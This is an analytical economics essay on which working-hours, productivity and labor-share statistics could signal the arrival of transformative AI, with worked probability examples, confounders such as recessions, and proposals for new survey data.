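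AI could realistically raise the average workweek while eliminating jobs, because many exposed jobs have fairly short weeks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 15.9 million Americans at work in 2025 were in office and administrative support, and they averaged 36.9 hours. If AI eliminated all of those jobs and nobody who lost one found another, total national hours would fall by almost 10 percent, but the average workweek among people still working would rise by about nine minutes.

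Managers and people in business and finance work longer weeks, averaging 41.2 hours. If all 30.1 million of them lost their jobs instead, the average week would fall by about 41 minutes. The workweek could therefore seem to lengthen or shorten depending on which occupations AI reaches first, and neither change would show how many jobs were lost.

Average hours also change when people move between jobs with different hours. Service workers average 34.5 hours a week, about five fewer than managers and professionals as a group. Under rapid AI progress, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 percent of the labor force to 57 percent by 2050. If those 11 points came from jobs with the same hours as managers and professionals, the average week would shrink by about 34 minutes, even if no employer changed anyone's schedule.

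Part-time work by older people has a similar effect. If two million retired Americans took 20-hour jobs, perhaps because they needed money or AI tools made the work easier, the average week would fall by about 14 minutes even though total hours worked would rise. Many short weeks are also temporary. Of the 36.6 million people who worked less than 35 hours in a typical survey week in 2025, 9.1 million usually worked full time but worked less that week for reasons such as illness or time off.

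### Recessions

Employers have tended to cut hours before jobs at the start of a recession. In the recovery, they lengthened the workweek before hiring because they weren't yet sure customers would return. A forecaster who saw the average week drop in 2029 might attribute to AI a cyclical decline that would reverse within a few years. The household series swings more with the business cycle than the payroll series, partly because firms keep reporting standard weeks for salaried staff when business is slow.

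Forecasters on Metaculus apparently expect some of the job loss they predict to come with a shrinking economy. Their median forecast for 2035 is a 2.2 percent loss of employment overall, but only 1.2 percent if the economy is growing. The difference is nearly half of the expected loss, although fewer people answered the second question and the difference is small next to the uncertainty in either forecast.

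Average weekly hours do not always fall in a recession. In the United States they rose early in the pandemic, probably because the loss of part-time jobs raised the average more than shorter weeks for other workers lowered it. In Germany, where firms use short-time work, the same shock mainly reduced hours rather than employment.

Whether hiring or hours fall first could help distinguish the effects of AI from an ordinary downturn. When demand falls, firms usually cut hours before they slow hiring. In AI-exposed jobs, hiring of young people has slowed while the workweek has barely changed. This is only suggestive, since a cautious employer may also stop hiring before cutting hours in a downturn. Overall, hours are not currently falling, and the average workweek in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series was 0.1 percent longer in the third quarter of 2026 than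 a year earlier.

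## Which hours figures would signal transformative AI?

A good indicator of transformative AI would probably appear if such AI had arrived, and probably would not appear otherwise. Hours statistics tend to fail the second condition because they also change for other reasons. The average workweek may well shrink once machines do most of the work, but it also shrinks in recessions, after new labor laws and when shops hire students to work weekends.

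### Weighing a signal

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will have spread through the economy by 2032. An indicator has a 40 percent chance of appearing if it has, and a 4 percent chance if it hasn't. (These numbers are invented to show the method.) Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain transformative AI, and the indicator appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 36 of the other 900, as a false alarm. If the forecaster sees the indicator, the chance that transformative AI has arrived is

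*40 ÷ (40 + 36) = 53 percent*

If the chance of a false alarm were 25 percent instead of 4, the indicator would appear in 225 of the 900 futures without transformative AI, and seeing it would raise the forecaster's estimate from 10 percent to only 15 percent (40 ÷ 265). Even if the indicator appeared in 80 of the 100 futures with transformative AI instead of 40, the estimate would reach only 26 percent. Reducing false alarms therefore matters more than catching every true case.

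If the better indicator doesn't appear, the estimated probability of transformative AI falls only from 10 percent to 6.5 percent, because the indicator would be absent in 60 percent of cases even with transformative AI.

Transformative AI caused none of the past sharp falls in working hours, so their frequency gives a rough false-alarm rate. American hours fell sharply in the 1930s, after 2008 and in 2020, or about three times in ten decades. An indicator based only on a sharp fall would therefore have roughly a 30 percent chance of a false alarm per decade, close to the weak case above.

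Counting only falls in hours that last for years outside a recession, while output grows, would probably remove all three false alarms. But ten decades without a false alarm don't prove the risk is zero. A common rule of thumb adds one alarm and two decades to the record, which gives 1 in 12, or 8 percent. With that figure, the indicator would raise the forecaster's estimate to 35 percent. One country's history is too short to justify the 4 percent in the first example.

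### The sign test

The sign test compares the direction of hours with the direction of hourly pay. If hours fall because people want more free time, employers have to compete for fewer hours, and pay rises. If hours fall because employers need less labor, pay tends to fall too. Falling hours therefore suggest chosen leisure when pay rises and displacement when pay falls. The test also works for ordinary growth, which raises pay and lets people afford more time off, as in the United States between 1890 and 1919.

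The sign test gave the wrong answer in two of the worst job crises on record. In 1933 the government's industry codes cut hours and raised hourly pay, so the test would have suggested that workers were choosing leisure when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. In the second quarter of 2020, according to investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020), output per hour rose at an annual rate of 10.6 percent and labor cost per unit of output at 8.5 percent, which implies that average hourly compensation was rising at about 20 percent a year. Few people were getting raises that large. Employers had furloughed many low-paid workers, which raised the average pay of those still working.

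The Employment Cost Index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates for a fixed mix of jobs, avoids most of that problem. Inflation is harder to allow for, because a jump in prices can make real pay fall even if employers want as much labor as before. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent but fell at a rate of 3.3 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

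Transformative AI could also make both explanations true at once. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar imagines that AI makes the economy much richer but shifts production from labor toward capital, and that the government gives everyone a million dollars a year. Many people would stop working, and wages could well fall too. Under the sign test, this would count as displacement, but these people would be far better off. Household income from all sources would distinguish the two situations, because it rises in Chandar's example and falls when people simply lose their jobs.

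The sign test also doesn't measure how powerful AI is. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, pay climbs to almost seven times its original level before it collapses. If people took some of that gain as time off, hours would fall while pay rose, which would look like a long boom until machines did most tasks. The sign test can help explain a fall in hours that a forecaster has already found, but it can't replace the indicators that follow.

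### Hours per prime-age adult

The best hours figure to watch is weekly hours per adult for people aged 25 to 54. It falls whether employers shorten the workweek or cut jobs, and changes in schooling and retirement barely affect it. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that 80.7 percent of Americans in this age group had a job in November 2026. Those at work average about 40 hours a week, which makes roughly 32 hours per adult across the whole group.

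The threshold for a signal of transformative AI should be a faster fall in hours than ordinary causes have produced. European work years shrank by 1.4 percent a year between 1913 and 1929, and the American factory week by 1.3 percent a year between 1914 and 1920. After the financial crisis, hours per American aged 25 and over fell about 1.2 percent a year between 2007 and 2013. A fall of 2 percent a year for three years, with output growing throughout, would be faster than all of these. It would lower the prime-age average from 32 hours a week to about 30. If no one's workweek changed, it would lower the employment rate from 80.7 percent to about 76.

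The threshold of 2 percent a year is a judgment call. A threshold of 4 percent would produce almost no false alarms, but it would also miss a slower transformation.

One reason to wait three years is that monthly figures are noisy. In November 2026 the number of jobs fell by 6,000 while unemployment also fell. The estimate of September's job gain has dropped from 60,000 in the October report to 3,000 now, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The published figures also appear to show that the labor force shrank by a million people in a year, but Berger explains that the Bureau adopts new population estimates each January without revising earlier months. An experimental series that smooths out the resulting jump shows growth of 337,000.

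Total hours are a less useful signal than hours per adult. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) points out that for about two years American businesses have produced more with nearly the same number of hours. In the year to mid-2026, output rose 2.5 percent and hours 0.2 percent. Indeed suggests this may reflect efficiency gains, better use of existing workers or early effects of AI. But the labor force is growing slowly, so total hours would have stalled even if employers wanted more workers.

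### Output per hour

Transformative AI should make output per hour grow much faster than normal, even if the workweek never changes. American output per hour in nonfarm business has grown 2.1 percent a year since 1947. It grew 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and has grown 2.1 percent a year since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest annual figure, also 2.1 percent, for the year to the third quarter of 2026.

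A reasonable threshold for transformative AI is growth in output per hour of 4 percent a year for five years, nearly double the long-run rate. Output per hour would then be 22 percent higher after five years, compared with 11 percent at the usual pace. Forecasters on the Metaculus hub expect growth of about 2.5 percent a year through 2035.

A single quarter of fast productivity growth is not enough to signal transformative AI. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized figure that would nearly meet the threshold, but the rates for the previous two quarters were 0.8 and 1.4 percent. The 10.6 percent rate in 2020 lasted one quarter. Output per hour also jumped in 2009, when firms cut jobs faster than sales fell, but its growth over that business cycle was unusually slow.

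Mistakes in counting hours also affect this measure. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. The revision raised measured growth in output per hour since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The Bureau adds an estimate of off-the-clock work from the household survey, so the result depends on how honestly people report their hours.

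### Labor's share of income

In most models of very capable AI, income moves from workers to the owners of machines. The labor share fell to 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but this may not be a sign of transformative AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares that figure with 63.9 percent in early 2000.

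Most of the decline in labor's share of national income happened too early for AI to be the cause. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the decline began in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The share had mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco thinks that even the recent productivity gains came before AI had much effect (cited in Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

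The latest drop, from 53.7 to 52.8 percent in a single quarter, has a simple explanation in the Bureau's own figures:

*labor share = labor cost per unit of output ÷ price per unit of output*

In that quarter, labor cost per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.2 percent across the business sector, while prices rose at 7.4 percent. Over three months, those rates amount to increases of 0.3 and 1.8 percent, enough to lower labor's share by about 0.8 points, nearly the whole drop. Hours worked rose slightly, and unit profits at nonfinancial corporations grew at an annual rate of 43 percent. Companies raised prices faster than pay, which can lower labor's share without machines replacing any workers.

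A fall in the labor share is better evidence of transformative AI if hours per prime-age adult fall too, because price increases can lower the share without directly reducing hours. But the share and hours also fell together in the years around the financial crisis. In the 2000s the share lost at most about a point a year, so a cautious threshold would be a loss of 1.5 points a year for three years, from 52.8 percent to about 48, alongside a 2 percent annual fall in hours.

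A forecaster also has to compare figures from the same series. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. Anyone who placed that 49.6 percent after the Bureau's 52.8 would see a false three-point drop in one quarter.

### Long-hours professions and exposed jobs

Shorter weeks for lawyers and managers would not be a clear sign of AI on their own, even though language models do much of the same work, because the longest weeks had been shrinking by about 20 minutes a year since 2007, well before chatbots. Managers averaged about 41 hours in 2025, so reaching a threshold of 38 hours by 2030 would require a drop of over half an hour a year, about twice as fast as that trend.

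Even that would be weak evidence, because transformative AI could push professional hours either way. If an AI system that knows a client's file let any lawyer take over from any other, firms would have less reason to pay extra for someone who is always available, and long weeks might disappear without anyone losing their job. But firms might hire fewer juniors while the remaining partners stay as busy as ever. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives firms a strong reason to automate.

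Total hours in exposed occupations are more informative. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one supervisor. The shop serves as many customers with a quarter of the hours, so hours fall unless the number of customers quadruples. Displacement in an occupation means that output per hour grows faster than sales.

The same thing regularly happens without transformative AI. Farming has fed more people with a shrinking share of workers for two centuries. American manufacturing output has grown 0.2 percent a year since late 2019 while hours worked have fallen 0.3 percent a year. One shrinking occupation is therefore no evidence of transformative AI, and the indicator should cover the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. If total hours in those jobs fell 3 percent a year for three years while the industries that employ those workers grew, the decline would be hard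 to explain by ordinary causes.

The American data are far from that point. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI has grown slightly since late 2022. Exposed jobs are also unusually easy to do from home, and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) cites research in which remote work predicted the fall in junior hiring more reliably than AI did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for remote work, so the dispute remains open.

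### The same break in several countries

If hours per prime-age adult fell below trend in the United States, Germany and Denmark at about the same time, no single country's laws could explain the drop. German employers would probably shorten weeks and American employers would cut jobs, but hours per adult would fall either way. Each country needs its own baseline. Hours per worker in Europe were already falling before chatbots, so the threshold there should count only the decline beyond that trend.

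A fall in working hours across many countries would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Hours also fell in many countries during the Depression, the financial crisis and the pandemic, and after the First World War, when the eight-hour day spread largely through politics. A better check is whether hours fall more in countries and industries that use more AI.

| Indicator and threshold | What it would show | What else could cause it | Source and delay |
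|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per prime-age adult fall 2% a year for three years while output grows | The economy uses less labor, through shorter weeks or fewer jobs | Slow recovery from a recession, new benefits, people choosing time off | Household survey, under a month |
| Output per hour grows 4% a year for five years | Much faster production, even with a steady workweek | Layoffs of less productive workers, undercounted hours | Productivity release, about five weeks after each quarter, with later revisions |
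| Labor share falls 1.5 points a year for three years while hours per adult fall | Income moves from workers to owners | A deep slump, rising prices and profits | Productivity release, about two months after each quarter |
| Managers' average week drops below 38 hours by 2030 | AI takes over part of long-hours work | Changing attitudes to work, an old trend | Household survey, yearly tables |
| Hours in the most exposed fifth of jobs fall 3% a year for three years while output grows | Displacement across many occupations | Remote work, offshoring, interest rates | Household survey, under a month but noisy; private payroll records, about two months, full-time staff only |
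| Hours per prime-age adult break downward in several countries at once | A cause beyond one country's laws | Global recession, pandemic, similar reforms | National labor force surveys, a few months, with differing definitions |

Several indicators together can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. In the invented example, a second independent indicator as good as the first would raise the forecaster's estimate from 53 percent to 92 percent. The first two indicators in the table, hours per adult and output per hour, are not independent. If the government undercounts hours, the first looks too low and the second too high, so a single error could cause a false alarm in both. The labor share is calculated without the hours count, so it is a better indicator to combine with either of them.

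### Could AI transform the economy while hours barely move?

Early industry transformed production without shortening the workweek, and AI could do the same if people still have to do some of the necessary tasks. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week on tasks that AI learns to do almost instantly and 4 hours on tasks it can't do. The researcher could then spend all 40 hours on the remaining tasks and finish ten times as many projects in the same workweek.

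Economists disagree about how long such bottlenecks would last. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews growth models whose predictions range from modest near-term gains to explosive growth. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), AI remains a tool as long as production needs scarce human thinking. Output rises, but AI's share of income grows only for a while and then shrinks. Once human thinking is no longer essential, growth speeds up, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and the human share of the economy gradually vanishes. The paper calls AI "transformative" only in this second case, and under that definition the objection mostly disappears. Under the broader definition of a change as large as the industrial revolution, AI could qualify while people are still the bottleneck.

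Institutions could also keep the workweek from changing. Chandar imagines a government that pays a million dollars a year only to people who work 40 hours a week. Most people would work 40 hours, regardless of demand for their labor. Less extreme versions already exist, such as overtime rules that start at 40 hours and health insurance that comes with a job. People may also keep working because they like it.

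Some economists seem to expect hours and jobs to respond less than output. Everyone who answered a Wall Street Journal panel survey expected AI to raise productivity, but only 5 of 15 expected a net loss of jobs. Chandar, one of the five, was looking about 50 years ahead and expected people to work less mainly because they would be rich enough not to need a job.

The objection is correct that steady hours are poor evidence against transformative AI, but it doesn't apply to output per hour. If AI transformed production while hours held steady, output per hour would have to rise sharply, unless official statistics missed the new output. The objection is therefore a reason to give output per hour at least as much weight as hours.

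Slow adoption causes a different kind of delay. Tawil describes a "patient" camp, which expects AI's effects to spread over decades because the systems are unreliable and firms are hard to reorganize, and an "alarmed" camp, which expects AI to replace a large portion of office work within about ten years. If the patient camp is right, economic data could lag far behind what AI can do. The indicators in the table can detect transformative AI only after employers have used it long enough to change how much labor they buy.

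### Data that nobody collects yet

The American household survey records people's hours and occupations but has no questions about AI, so researchers have to guess who uses it from exposure scores. Goldschlag, of the think tank Economic Innovation Group, adds that the survey is too small to follow groups such as programmers in their early twenties. He proposes a supplement with questions about which tasks people use AI for and how intensively. That would be the most direct improvement for studying hours, because the same person would report both their hours and their AI use.

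A second proposal would use government records instead of a survey. States collect wage records from employers for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau turns them into quarterly figures on employment, pay, hiring and departures. These records cover millions of workers but don't list their occupations. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from tax returns or requiring employers to report them, as Washington state has begun to do. The figures would arrive about three quarters late, but they could show whether hiring in exposed jobs is collapsing nationwide, including at small firms that the private payroll data mostly miss. They would show hours only if employers reported those too.

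Other proposals would measure who is using AI. Estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025 run from 9 to 78 percent, depending on the survey and the definition. Goldschlag wants the Census Bureau to link firms' answers about AI to their employees' records, which would let researchers compare hiring at firms with and without AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends that the Labor Department arrange for AI developers to share anonymized usage data, and for payroll and recruiting companies to share data on jobs and pay. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes combining such usage data with surveys in an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI.

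Asking employers directly is quicker but less reliable. One suggestion is to add questions to the monthly survey of job openings about how many hires and layoffs were due to AI. Goldschlag expects the answers to become less accurate over time, because a firm that has reorganized around AI can no longer tell which changes AI caused. In an existing Census Bureau survey, more than 95 percent of firms say AI has not changed their employment.

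The Bureau of Labor Statistics will start interviewing a new group of young people in 2027 and follow them for decades. In *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, the Foundation for American Innovation urges the Bureau to add AI questions before the first interviews. These young people will be looking for their first jobs in the years when hiring in occupations exposed to AI matters most, and the Bureau cannot go back later to record which AI tools they were using at the start.

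Measuring hidden leisure requires a different tool, and time diaries from a larger sample of office workers would help. Brookings also recommends including household time use in national accounts, which would show whether hours saved at work become rest, housework or unpaid extra work.

Changes to survey questions could also cause false alarms. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share that said yes jumped from 10 to 17 percent. A similar change to a question about working hours could be mistaken for the break in hours that forecasters were watching for.
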